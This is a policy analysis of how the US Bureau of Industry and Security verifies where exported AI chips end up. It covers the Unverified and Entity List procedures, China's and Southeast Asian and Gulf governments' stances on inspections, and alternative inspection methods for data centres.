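On 7 October 2022, the day it introduced its first controls on AI chips, BIS also published a policy on governments that prevent checks. Matthew Axelrod, then its head of enforcement, set it out in a memorandum. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* describes the procedure:

1. BIS asks the host government to arrange a check.
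2. If the check has not taken place after 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List.
3. If another 60 days pass after the company joins that list and the government still has not cooperated, BIS starts the process of adding it to the Entity List.

Suppose BIS asks Malaysia on 1 March 2027 for a visit to the data centre near Johor Bahru. The operator says inspectors are welcome at any time, but the responsible ministry never answers. BIS can begin adding the operator to the Unverified List on 30 April. If it completes that entry the same day, it can begin the Entity List procedure on 29 June. A company with a clean record could therefore be on the Entity List, the more serious of the two, in little more than four months without having refused anything.

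Listing is not automatic. In *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod*, Axelrod (2023) told a House subcommittee that BIS "may" place a company on either list at the end of the relevant period. The End-User Review Committee also has to vote before a company is added to the Entity List, so a company willing to be inspected has some chance to argue its case.

BIS gave the policy a legal basis by amending section 744.11 of the EAR, which governs the Entity List. It added a "sustained lack of cooperation by the host government" to the example reasons for listing a party. It also changed the section's heading to cover parties "at significant risk" of acting against American interests, because a company whose government blocks a visit may not have acted against those interests itself.

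A company may not know why it is on the Unverified List. Akin Gump notes that BIS gave one general explanation for all 31 companies it added on 7 October, so outsiders could not tell which had uncooperative governments and which had failed to produce their goods. Suppliers and customers might reasonably keep dealing with the first kind of company and avoid the second.

### The understanding with China

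American checks in China began after President Clinton's summit in Beijing in June 1998. The US Department of Commerce announced its hundredth in October 2000 and called it a good sign of cooperation. But according to USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004), China had for years frustrated American teams trying to find out whether computers and other licensed goods had gone to military users.

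In April 2004 the United States and China reached an End-Use Visit Understanding. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S., China Reach Agreement on Export Controls, Trade Promotion* (2004) says the understanding set out procedures for visits and a way to consult about problems. It was an exchange of letters between the Commerce Department and the Chinese Ministry of Commerce, according to BIS (2006).

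This made the ministry the channel for American visits. The ministry is also involved in the sales themselves, because since June 2007 BIS has required an end-user statement from it for most licensed exports to China worth more than $50,000. A single server with eight advanced AI chips costs several times that.

Kenneth Juster, then head of BIS, said in October 2004 that it could be more flexible about licences for countries that gave it access, but not for countries that denied it. He also said that visits in China were by then taking place without "any resistance" and had found no diversion. The 2022 policy also tied supply to access, but it threatened particular companies with a loss of supply, whereas Juster had mainly offered a country better terms.

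The arrangement had problems even in its early years. In 2006 both governments were still calling for its full implementation, and in January 2007 American inspectors general reported that BIS needed to improve its checks in China and Hong Kong, according to the US Department of Defense.

It also gave China more control than other countries have. *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach* (McClafferty and Mince, 2023) summarises a House Foreign Affairs Committee report, which found that every check in China needed the Chinese government's approval and had to take place within 180 days of shipment. BIS had up to five years to carry out checks elsewhere. The committee wanted the Commerce Department to renegotiate these terms or restrict exports to China further.

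The 180-day limit would be a serious weakness in checks on data centres. If servers arrived in Shanghai on 1 January 2027, an operator would know that after the end of June it could rent them to anyone without expecting a US inspection. The limit could also run out before the first 60-day period in the 2022 policy. If BIS asked for a visit 130 days after shipment, the ministry could hold the request until the 180 days had passed, and the 60-day period would still have ten days left. BIS could then list the company, but it would have lost its chance to inspect the servers.

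### How China responded to the 2022 policy

Axelrod told Congress that BIS had gone two years without a check in China before October 2022. Yet on the day of the announcement, BIS removed nine Chinese parties from the Unverified List because it had been able to verify them, which is a little hard to reconcile with his account. Seven had been on the list only since February. BIS did not explain whether it had visited them shortly before or had relied on other evidence.

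The 31 parties it added that day were all in China. They included two well-known universities, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest maker of flash memory. For every party on the Unverified List, including these 31, the second 60-day period began at once and would end on 6 December.

China became more cooperative before the deadline. In early December, Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said he had noticed a "change in attitude" at the Ministry of Commerce, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). On 15 December BIS announced that it had verified 26 Chinese companies and was taking them off the Unverified List.

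BIS also put YMTC on the Entity List that day. Wiley's *U.S. Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List* (2022) reports that BIS's stated reason was the risk that YMTC would divert goods to Huawei and Hikvision. YMTC was one of 36 parties in the same rule, most of them Chinese, and BIS did not cite a blocked check for any of them.

The number of visits then rose quickly. Axelrod told senators that by mid-2023 BIS had completed more than 90 checks in China in seven months (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China*). The total for fiscal 2023 was more than 130, which Axelrod called an all-time high and said had cleared a backlog of over two years. BIS had taken more than two years to complete its first hundred checks.

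These figures suggest that the monthly number fell from about 13 to about eight during the year. The comparison is rough because both totals are minimums, but one would expect a fall once BIS had worked through the older requests. It is unclear how the backlog fitted with the 180-day limit. Either China waived the limit for old shipments, or many of the requests concerned newer ones.

BIS does not appear to have published a comparable number for China in 2025 or 2026. The Inspector General's June 2026 audit stops at fiscal 2024 and deals mainly with BIS's own delays. It is therefore unclear whether China still admits inspectors as readily as it did in 2023.

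In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to foreign affiliates at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. It suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce with China, and has since prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. If the rule returns, an Entity List entry for a company in Shanghai would also restrict supplies to a data centre it owns in Malaysia. China now has Decree 835, under which it could prohibit companies from helping BIS. A Chinese company under such a prohibition would break Chinese law if it helped BIS and risk an Entity List entry if it refused.

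### Russia did not give way

The same threat had much less effect in Russia. In December 2022 BIS added nine Russian parties to the Entity List because it had been unable to complete checks on them for 60 days or more. They included a microelectronics maker and a branch of the state company that runs Russian seaports. An official told the Senate that by January 2024 BIS had moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List, Export Compliance Daily reported.

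After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States stopped most exports of advanced technology to Russia. Adding a Russian company to the Entity List then cut off little that it could still lawfully buy, so Moscow had almost no reason to admit American officials to keep a company off the list. Chinese companies still bought large amounts of American technology without a licence, so they had more to lose from being listed.

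The threat should therefore work best on countries that buy a lot from the United States and expect to keep buying, as Malaysia does with AI chips. It weakens as BIS restricts more sales to a country, because BIS has less left to withhold. BIS would have less influence over a Chinese data centre, for example, if it were going to refuse licences for advanced chips there anyway, unless the company also needed other American goods.

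### Companies that defeated their own checks

BIS can also list a company for its own obstruction. In September 2025 it added AR Sales, an Indian company, to the Entity List, without accusing the Indian government of anything. According to BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), AR Sales had diverted American goods to Russia or tried to, and its "dilatory, evasive, or misleading behavior" about its imports had prevented end-use checks or made them inaccurate.

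The same rule covers Dentun Elektronik, a Turkish company. BIS said the company had exported to Russia the type of electronics that Russia's weapons industry needs, and had repeatedly prevented a check.

These cases do not raise the fairness problem that arises when a company is willing to be inspected but the government is unwilling to allow it. They are weak evidence of how BIS responds to obstruction alone, because it also accused both companies of diversion.

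The reference to inaccurate checks matters for data centres because an operator can let an officer in and still defeat the purpose of the visit by presenting replica hardware or an allocation log that omits a tenant. If BIS discovers the deception, it can treat it as seriously as a refusal to allow entry.

### Access is not the same as a good inspection

The Chinese figures are good evidence that the threat of listing can get inspectors into buildings. China also lifted most of its strict Covid controls in December 2022, which made visits of all kinds easier and probably helped BIS reach 130 checks in the year. But the reopening does not explain how the visits resumed, because Estevez reported the ministry's change of attitude before the reopening had had time to matter, and BIS announced the 26 removals only 69 days after the new policy.

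The number of completed checks is a much weaker guide to what inspectors learned. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, said in November 2022 that the Chinese ministry had routinely constrained checks when she was in government, and had sometimes allowed only half a day for one. She doubted BIS could be sure nobody had doctored the books it saw, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New UVL Policies Could Lead to More Entity Listings* (2022). She was describing visits before the policy changed, and BIS has not published anything showing whether later ones were longer or more open.

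In a half-day visit of four hours, an inspector who spent five minutes on each server could check only 48 labels. The chance of finding at least one gap would be about 91 percent if 5 percent of the servers were missing, but only about 38 percent if 1 percent were missing. Reading the labels would also leave no time to test any of the machines or open an allocation log.

The 60-day deadline gives the host government no reason to allow more than a short, supervised visit. It can wait until the eighth week to permit one and still avoid any listing if BIS accepts the check as complete. The operator would by then have had almost two months to prepare. A government that wanted to protect a company might find this safer than refusing, since a favourable rating ends the matter.

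BIS could reduce the problem by recording how long each visit lasted, what the officer asked to see and what the host withheld. If the officer could not inspect enough to confirm the end use, BIS should rate the check "unverified", even if the ministry cooperated in arranging it. Nikakhtar expected that many Chinese companies would fail to provide a check that met American standards, yet 26 came off the Unverified List within a month of her remarks. Either they were more forthcoming than she expected or BIS was easier to satisfy, and the published record does not show which.

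### Penalties for whole countries

In the rule of November 2026, BIS went beyond individual companies. It said that the Commerce Department would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the new controls and would consider a range of measures:

- restrictions on imports from the country into the United States;
- new licence requirements for exports of advanced chips to it;
- a lower status for the country in the American export control system;
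- Entity List entries and temporary export bans for foreign companies or people involved in the evasion.

BIS could impose some of these quickly. The rule already lets the Secretary of Commerce add countries to the five that newly need a licence, after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The threat of being added matters most to countries whose companies can still buy the chips without a licence. Malaysia already has the licence requirement, so the greater danger for Malaysian companies is that BIS starts refusing licences or lowers the country's status.

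A lower status can affect far more than AI chips, because the EAR sort countries into groups and give the more trusted ones more licence exceptions. In one far-reaching downgrade, the United States withdrew Hong Kong's preferential treatment in 2020 after Beijing imposed a national security law on the territory, and BIS stopped listing it as a destination separate from China.

Import restrictions would be a still broader measure, and probably a slower one. The Export Control Reform Act deals with exports, so the US government would presumably have to use another law, such as section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows restrictions on imports that threaten national security.

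The rule's summary and background do not define tolerating evasion or mention a refused end-use check as an example. A government that knows about a smuggling network and leaves it alone would clearly be at risk. A government that refuses American inspectors but investigates and prosecutes smugglers itself would have a strong argument that it objects to foreign officials on its territory, not to enforcement. BIS could still argue that it cannot confirm what those local investigations found, so such a government would be wise to share its results.

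BIS also might not make these decisions itself. Stan reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) that, according to BIS, the National Security Council and the Treasury directed and wrote the November rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations called this unprecedented for a BIS rule. If the same offices decide on penalties, a dispute over data centre access could become part of a wider negotiation over tariffs or security.

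### Whether companies should pay for their government's decision

A company has a serious complaint if it welcomes inspectors but loses its suppliers because a ministry did not answer a request for a check. It cannot order the ministry to act, and in some countries it would break the law by admitting the officer without permission. Akin Gump notes that, as the rule itself acknowledges, a company can be placed on the Entity List through circumstances "outside of its own control". The company cannot easily clear its name, because it has to show BIS that it is genuine and its government is blocking the check that would usually show this.

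BIS answers that listing is a response to risk and need not imply fault. If BIS cannot carry out a check, whether because of the ministry or the company, it does not know where the goods are or who uses them. It also argues that a foreign government acts against American security interests when it persistently and deliberately prevents checks.

Another argument for BIS's position is that if a blocked check had no consequences for the company, a government could protect a smuggler by refusing every visit. Dishonest buyers would then have a reason to set up in countries that did so, and BIS could not tell them from the honest companies there.

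This reasoning justifies caution about new sales, so it supports the Unverified List fairly well, but it is less persuasive for the Entity List. BIS knows no more about the company on day 120 than it did on day 60. The longer delay may make BIS more suspicious of the government, but it is hardly evidence against a company that has asked for an inspection throughout. The heavier penalty makes most sense as a way to press the government through a company it cares about. That may be effective, as the Chinese case suggests, and it probably does not legally invalidate the government's consent, but BIS should not describe the penalty purely as risk management.

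BIS could make the policy fairer without giving up the pressure. It could state in each Entity List entry whether the company or the government prevented the check, so that customers would not mistake a willing company for an evasive one. It could also review licence applications from willing companies case by case, even after listing them, and reserve the presumption of denial for companies with evidence against them.

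Country-wide penalties avoid part of this objection because they target the government that made the decision, but they make another part worse. A new licence requirement would also affect operators that BIS had already inspected and found reliable, and import restrictions could hurt exporters with no connection to AI chips, such as furniture makers. For individual companies, the November rule is narrower than the 2022 policy. It threatens Entity List entries for those "involved in such activities", whereas the 2022 policy allows a company to be listed because its government never arranged the visit.

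## Positions of the countries that host the data centres

A government that hosts data centres can refuse American inspections, insist on inspecting the sites itself, or admit the inspectors in the hope of getting more chips. Of the five countries newly subject to BIS's licence requirement in November 2026, only Singapore has clearly said it will help American officials check companies there. Malaysia is building its own controls, and Indonesia and Thailand have spoken about chip diversion but not about inspections. Brazil's position is the least clear. Some of these governments have questions about the new licences, but that doesn't mean they object to inspections. None of the four in Southeast Asia appears to have publicly refused one.

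### From the Moonshot accusation to the November rule

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of training its model on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand to get round American export controls. He also accused it of copying an Anthropic model's abilities on a large scale. The Chinese magazine Caijing reported in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had scored close to the best American models in several tests.

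The training that Kratsios described may have been legal. Wiley notes that American controls did not then bar data centres from giving Chinese customers remote access. Caijing lists three exceptions: a tenant that rented without permission while on an American blacklist, one that hid its real owner behind a shell company, and one that smuggled the chips to China. If none of these applied, neither Moonshot nor the Thai operator had clearly broken American law.

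On 7 August foreign media reported that BIS's enforcement staff had begun reviewing how Chinese AI companies obtained Nvidia chips and computing power through third parties. According to Caijing, this was the first such review to cover remote rentals as well as smuggling. Ten days later the Chinese news site Guancha reported, in *中国AI出海，要避免四个误区，两条腿走路* (2026), that the Commerce Department had sent subpoenas to three AI companies in Singapore. This is weak evidence, because the article covers the subpoenas in only part of a sentence and does not name the companies. Subpoenas demand documents or testimony, so they do not show that BIS asked to visit a data centre.

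On 16 November BIS announced the rule that extended licensing requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Department said these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement is separate from section 744.24's control on large rentals and applies even if a data centre has no Chinese tenants. For example, a hospital group in Jakarta that buys AI servers to read its own X-rays may need a licence.

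Because American companies are exempt from the requirement, an American cloud company building in Johor can receive its chips without a licence, while a Malaysian one building next door has to apply. BIS also restored earlier licence requirements for three existing country groups and, according to Morrison Foerster, gave some shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive.

Zeng Lei writes in *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (2026), an article for the Chinese site Huxiu, that BIS will review applications for the five countries case by case and consider each country's export controls and cooperation with BIS. A government could then help its own companies get chips by arranging end-use checks promptly, even without a formal agreement linking the checks to chip access.

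### Singapore: American checks with local help

The day after BIS announced the rule, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore could facilitate American checks on companies there if the US government had concerns about how they used advanced chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). He added that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but would take "clear and firm" action against businesses that used Singapore to circumvent them or broke its own laws.

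Wong's two positions are compatible because Singapore can decline to enforce American export law and still consent to American officials making inquiries on its territory. Its Strategic Goods (Control) Act mainly follows lists of military and dual-use goods that many countries have agreed on, whereas the United States added its category for advanced AI chips, 3A090, on its own. Singapore can still use its fraud laws against people who lie to buy the chips. In February 2025, its prosecutors charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment.

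Singapore had already admitted American inspectors. In a joint statement, the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) said that BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials had carried out an "on-site, in-person, end-use check" at Megaspeed in June 2025. They also interviewed Alice Huang, then the company's chief executive. Tham reports that the check covered goods, documents and compliance with the declared end use. Neither government appears to have published the findings or BIS's rating.

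The two departments called the visit an "enforcement action" and said that the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. That description weakens the American argument that an officer on an end-use check merely asks questions. Singapore's participation mattered because the sovereignty objection is mainly to visits by foreign officers that lead to criminal cases.

The two countries can reach different conclusions about the same company because they apply different laws. Singapore's police and customs began their own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. Police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed those offences, but warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore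 has also barred her from returning, and its investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue.

Megaspeed said it had cooperated with the American inspections. According to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), the company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance with export controls.

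Singapore's cooperation gives BIS access to relatively few machines. Nvidia attributed to Singapore 22 percent of its global revenue from chip sales, but only 1 percent of the chips are used there, according to 2025 figures that Tham cites. Most go directly to other countries. An inspector in Singapore may find the contracts, the ownership records and the executives who approved a rental, but would often have to go to Malaysia or elsewhere to see the servers. Wong also did not specify which operating logs American officials could examine.

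Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, was seeking a dependable supply of chips for the country's own users, Ng (2026) reports in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. On 17 November she met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and they agreed to follow up on practical arrangements. Singapore's trade and digital ministries were also consulting affected companies and American officials about the rule, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026).

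Neither government has announced a deal to allow inspections in return for licences. Singapore allowed the Megaspeed check 17 months before the new requirement, so it was not simply reacting to the threat of losing chips. It also has a reputation as a business hub to protect, as Wong said. The licence requirement gives it another reason to keep admitting inspectors.

### Malaysia: permits and a proposed disclosure law

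Malaysia has written more extensive rules of its own for American chips than Singapore has, but has said less about visits by American inspectors. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry announced that companies needed a permit to export or tranship high-performance American AI chips, or to move them through Malaysia. The ministry relied on the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires companies to give the authorities at least 30 days' notice if they know or reasonably suspect that an item not on the country's control list will be misused. Malaysia introduced the rule under pressure from Washington to stop chips from reaching China, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

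The permit rule covers chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it, but not the rental of chips that stay there. This gap affected Malaysia's response to allegations about Speedmatrix, the local unit of Megaspeed. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix and that he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centres.

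Six days later Malaysia was investigating the unit, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), which does not say under which law. The government had received no evidence that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips in violation of American rules. Johari said anyone who made such a claim had to name the company and produce the shipping manifests.

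Malaysia wants evidence of a violation before it investigates a company. This is reasonable, but it can lead to a deadlock because BIS may need a visit to get that evidence. BIS could give Malaysian investigators the relevant serial numbers and shipping records and ask them to find the servers. In a case about rentals, the investigators would also need the operator's own records.

Johari also told operators to comply with the new American rules. He described the chips as strategic assets and said the rules would give investors "clear direction". Malaysia was seeking clarification from Washington about licensing and about services to third parties, and planned to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects of the requirements. Johari expected American authorities to require more customer checks for some transactions, and AsiaOne reports no objection from him. But customer checks can be done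 entirely on paper, so his remarks don't show whether Malaysia would admit a BIS officer to a data hall.

Tan reports that by 24 November the government was preparing an advisory for operators about companies blacklisted by the United States. The advisory could help operators avoid prohibited tenants, but it is not a statement about inspections.

Malaysia is also considering a law that would help it monitor data centres. According to Johari, companies planning to build one would have to disclose who operates it, where it is and how many AI chips they are bringing in. This would give officials a much better starting point than shipment records. Johari did not mention tenants. Because he spoke of applicants, it is also unclear what the 117 projects that already have approval would have to disclose.

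Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* reports that officials would use electricity consumption to find missing chips, and identifies the lack of physical audits as a weakness. A reading far below what the declared chips need would be a good reason to investigate, though the operator might be waiting for customers. Power readings also would not identify the tenants.

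If Malaysia passes the law, it could send its own officials to investigate low readings. Johari has not said that these checks would replace American ones. Malaysia may want the information for its own planning and still let BIS visit.

Malaysia's government has a strong interest in a continued supply of chips and customers for its data centres. The country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Computing capacity under contract at data centres in Johor grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300, according to Structure Research figures that Caijing cites.

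Some of the growth in Malaysia's data-centre industry depends on Chinese tenants. Zeng writes that DayOne and Bridge Data Centres, the region's two largest data-centre borrowers, both rent capacity to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Banks may become reluctant to lend if an operator has to choose between American chips and Chinese customers. Inspections could help Malaysian companies persuade BIS to approve more chips, but could also make some Chinese tenants leave. Malaysia therefore has commercial reasons to accept inspections and to limit what inspectors see.

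### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Thailand's foreign minister said in a television interview that he was aware of American concerns about chips passing through the country to inappropriate destinations. He said Thailand would have to talk to the United States about what to do next, according to Zeng. His response leaves open whether American officials would visit, Thailand would carry out its own inspections, or neither would happen.

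In 2019 Thailand passed a law on trade in goods related to weapons of mass destruction. The law would be hard to use against an ordinary commercial rental such as the one Kratsios alleged, because neither the chips nor the tenant would necessarily be connected to such weapons. Thai investigators could still pursue false customs declarations or fraud if they had evidence of those offences.

Thailand also has new investment to protect. Its data centres had attracted about 750 billion baht ($22.6 billion) by February 2026, according to Zeng. GMI Cloud, an Nvidia partner, has been seeking a $300 million loan to buy chips for a Thai data centre that would serve the Chinese company Tencent. Under the draft terms, GMI Cloud would have to repay the whole loan early if the United States put Tencent on its list of restricted companies. The lender is therefore preparing for US restrictions on Tencent,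 whatever the Thai government decides about inspections.

Indonesia has promised more cooperation than Thailand. Indonesia's government said it was consulting industry and would implement American export controls, and its communications agency said officials were preparing a trade framework to prevent the diversion and misuse of sensitive technology. Zeng does not mention inspections in his account of either response. Indonesia could keep its promise through import records and customer checks, American visits, or both.

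Indonesia does not appear to have a control on AI chips like Malaysia's permit rule. It has been negotiating to join Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. Singapore is already a member. Joining may give Indonesia a regular channel for discussing chip supplies and diversion, but membership does not by itself give BIS permission to enter Indonesian data centres.

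Brazil controls exports of sensitive goods and related services under a 1995 law concerned with nuclear, chemical, biological and missile technology. Like the Thai law, it is poorly suited to commercial rentals of AI chips. Neither the law nor Brazil's place on the American list indicates whether Brazil would admit BIS inspectors, so companies there would need to ask the government.

Brazil may also get fewer visits for a practical reason, since BIS's published list of overseas posts includes none in Latin America.

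### What the Gulf governments agreed to

The United Arab Emirates got much easier access to AI chips the same month Kratsios made his accusation about Thailand. On 10 July 2026, BIS said it was approving the Emirati government and certain companies to receive advanced chips and servers without individual licences (BIS, *News and Updates*, 2026). It also moved the country to Country Group A:5, whose members can receive many controlled goods on easier terms.

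BIS's reasons included the Emirates' military partnership with the United States and support for American national security interests. The Emirates also reaffirmed commitments from a May 2025 AI framework, including a promise to match investment at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. Even if Malaysia tightened its controls considerably, it would have little comparable security support or investment to offer.

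The security terms are much less specific. In its announcement, BIS refers to the Emirates' "commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse" of American technology, but does not state how often approved companies must report, which logs they must keep or whether BIS may inspect their data centres. The companies may have accepted such terms in private.

Emirati companies may have to accept inspections for some goods other than AI chips. Under one of the licence exceptions that BIS opened to the UAE, in section 740.20 of the EAR, private recipients of Commerce-controlled military items must agree in writing to American end-use checks. BIS announced the approval for AI chips separately, so the same condition may not apply to them.

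The United States can also supervise data centres in the Emirates through the companies that run them. When the two governments announced the framework in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centres. BIS can subpoena those companies' records in the United States. The Emirates host a US export control officer in Dubai. This suggests they accept end-use checks in principle, but it does not establish what the officer may see in a data centre.

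In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the Saudi company Humain and the Emirati company G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It said both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish the detailed terms. That month Saudi Arabia and the United States also signed a broader AI partnership, which the White House said would protect American technology from foreign influence.

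Security and reporting conditions apply to Saudi Arabia, but it is not publicly known whether they include visits by American officials. When BIS announced a general exemption for approved Emirati companies in July 2026, it did not announce one for approved Saudi companies. As long as Saudi companies still need licences, BIS can set new conditions each time they apply for more chips. It has fewer chances to do this with Emirati companies that no longer need to apply, unless their approvals already give it continuing access.

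### Refusing, self-checking and accepting

The table compares the public positions on American inspections with what each government has sought or received.

| Country | Position on American inspections | Supply of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Will facilitate checks; took part in one in June 2025 | Negotiating "trusted access" |
| Malaysia | None stated; developing its own monitoring | Seeking clarification of the licence rules |
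| Thailand | None stated | Wants talks with the United States |
| Indonesia | None stated; has promised to implement American controls | Preparing a framework for legitimate trade |
| Brazil | Unclear | Needs licences, with an exemption for American companies |
| United Arab Emirates | Hosts a BIS officer; terms for AI data centres unpublished | Licence-free chips for the government and approved companies |
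| Saudi Arabia | Terms for AI data centres unpublished | Approved purchases by Humain, on security and reporting conditions |

None of the seven governments has publicly refused all American checks, whereas China allowed none for about two years before October 2022. A government could leave requests unanswered without announcing a refusal, but BIS does not appear to have published figures on how quickly these governments arrange visits. Outsiders can therefore judge only the governments' statements and the few public cases.

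Malaysia comes closest to checking data centres itself, but so far it has proposed to collect information about chips, not about tenants. If Parliament gave its officials suitable powers, they could require operators to admit them and show them logs, which would give them an advantage over BIS. The United States might still doubt that Malaysia would look hard for violations in an industry worth so much to its economy. Johari could reply that the United States also has an interest in the outcome, since it exempts American companies that compete with Malaysian ones.

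Singapore has the clearest record of accepting inspections, but there is no clear record that it did so in exchange for chips. The Gulf governments most clearly obtained chips through negotiation, though the public terms do not show that they accepted inspections in return. Malaysia would therefore have no published agreement to copy if it wanted to offer BIS access to data centres in exchange for faster licences.

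## Inspection arrangements that do not send American officials alone

Malaysia could offer to have its own officials inspect the data centre near Johor Bahru and share the results with BIS, or to have them inspect it together with American officials. BIS could also rely on private auditors, or on methods that need no outsider in the building.

The table compares these arrangements. The ratings come from Avellar and Grunewald, who considered how hard it would be for state-linked buyers, companies that hide behind shell firms, and brokers set up to resell chips to evade each method. They describe the ratings as their own judgement and did not test the methods. They did not rate visits by host officials.

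| Arrangement | What it can verify | Access it needs | Objection it eases | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host officials inspect and share results | Location, and tenants if local law opens the logs | Premises and records, for the host only | Sovereignty and much of the data objection | Not rated |
| Joint visit | The same, with an American witness | Premises and the records the host allows | Sovereignty | Not rated |
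| Accredited private auditors | Location, and tenants if they see the logs | Premises and records | Sovereignty, in part | High for on-site inspection, medium for auditing tenants' computing power |
| Live video | Location | Cameras in the data hall | Foreign officials on the premises | Medium |
| Short-notice return of chips | That the selected chips are within reach | None to the building, but staff must remove chips | Foreign officials on the premises, exposure of records | High |
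| Signal delay | Rough location of running chips | A network connection to each chip | Visits and exposure of records, but not fear of backdoors | High |

### Host officials, alone or with BIS

If Malaysia's Parliament gave its officials the necessary powers, they could look for the servers on BIS's list and report which were there and how the operator explained any that were missing. Malaysia would be investigating on its own territory, so the sovereignty objection would disappear. Malaysia could keep tenants' names in the country if BIS accepted a total for each Chinese parent company.

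BIS might doubt how thoroughly the officials had inspected. It could reduce that doubt by choosing the servers itself and having each chip respond to an attestation request from BIS. That would show that the officials had reached the right chips, but BIS would still depend on their word for where the chips were.

On a joint visit, an American official and a host-country official both see the racks. BIS and Singapore checked Megaspeed this way in June 2025. The host official can order the operator to produce a record and decide on the spot whether the American may copy it. The host official's presence also makes it much clearer that the host government has agreed to the inspection. The drawback is that two agencies have to agree on a date, and more people know it in advance.

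### Private auditors

Avellar and Grunewald favour private auditors largely because BIS has so few staff. They think even the $450 million that BIS requested for 2027 would not fully close the gap. BIS's officer in Singapore has a whole region to cover, while an accredited firm in Kuala Lumpur could reach Johor Bahru in a few hours and return every month.

Some of the audits that Avellar and Grunewald propose would take place at the chip exporter, not the data centre. Auditors would review whether exporters had properly checked their customers' owners, sites and intended uses. BIS would then compare the auditors' reports with its own licence and shipment records to find customers that an exporter had left out. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method medium, and "not invasive" because the work happens at the exporter. But this method verifies only what the exporter knew about the buyer.

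Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. The Super Micro indictment, which alleges that an auditor was "friendly", illustrates this risk. BIS could instead assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund financed by exporters.

A private auditor has no state powers, so host governments have less reason to object. But a government may regard the auditor as BIS's agent if it follows BIS's instructions and sends BIS the evidence. This is less likely if the auditor works for the operator under local law and gives BIS only a signed conclusion, though BIS then has less to check.

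### Live video

Avellar and Grunewald describe two kinds of video inspection. In the first, the operator installs fixed cameras that record the time and place and carry a digital certificate to prove which camera made the recording. Each camera is in view of another, so anyone who tampers with one appears on the other. In the second, an employee walks through the data hall with a camera while the inspector gives directions.

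The main danger of inspecting by live video is that the footage could be faked, since software can now generate convincing video in real time. The inspector can make faking harder with requests nobody could prepare for, such as asking staff to hold a handwritten code next to the server in rack 52 and then open the rack behind it. Reading the labels would take as long as it does in person, but nobody would have to travel.

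Nuclear inspectors have long used cameras, but monitoring declared sites can miss undeclared activity. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on declared sites in Iraq and missed a secret weapons programme. Similarly, a camera in the declared hall near Johor Bahru would not show a second hall that the operator never mentioned.

Video does not completely avoid the legal objections either. Swiss authorities have treated a foreign court's questioning of a witness in Switzerland by video as an official act there. Any customer records visible on camera raise the same data protection problems as they would during a visit.

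### Calling in selected chips

BIS could pick serial numbers at random and tell the operator to send those chips to the nearest American embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check that each chip was genuine and return it. An operator that had diverted its chips to Shenzhen would have trouble meeting the deadline.

To run such a scheme, BIS would need a registry of chips and their owners, and the embassies would need secure storage and people who could recognise a replica or a swapped label. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, and lending operators spare chips while theirs are away for inspection, but they don't give a price.

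They argue that the requests would add only a small fraction to the number of chips that data centres already replace. That depends on how much BIS wants to learn about each site. To have a 95 percent chance of noticing that 5 percent of a site's chips were missing, BIS would have to request 59 chips, more than a site with 8,000 normally replaces in a year. Five requests would be a light burden but have only a 23 percent chance of detecting the loss. Occasional requests therefore work better for checking a whole country than for checking one data centre.

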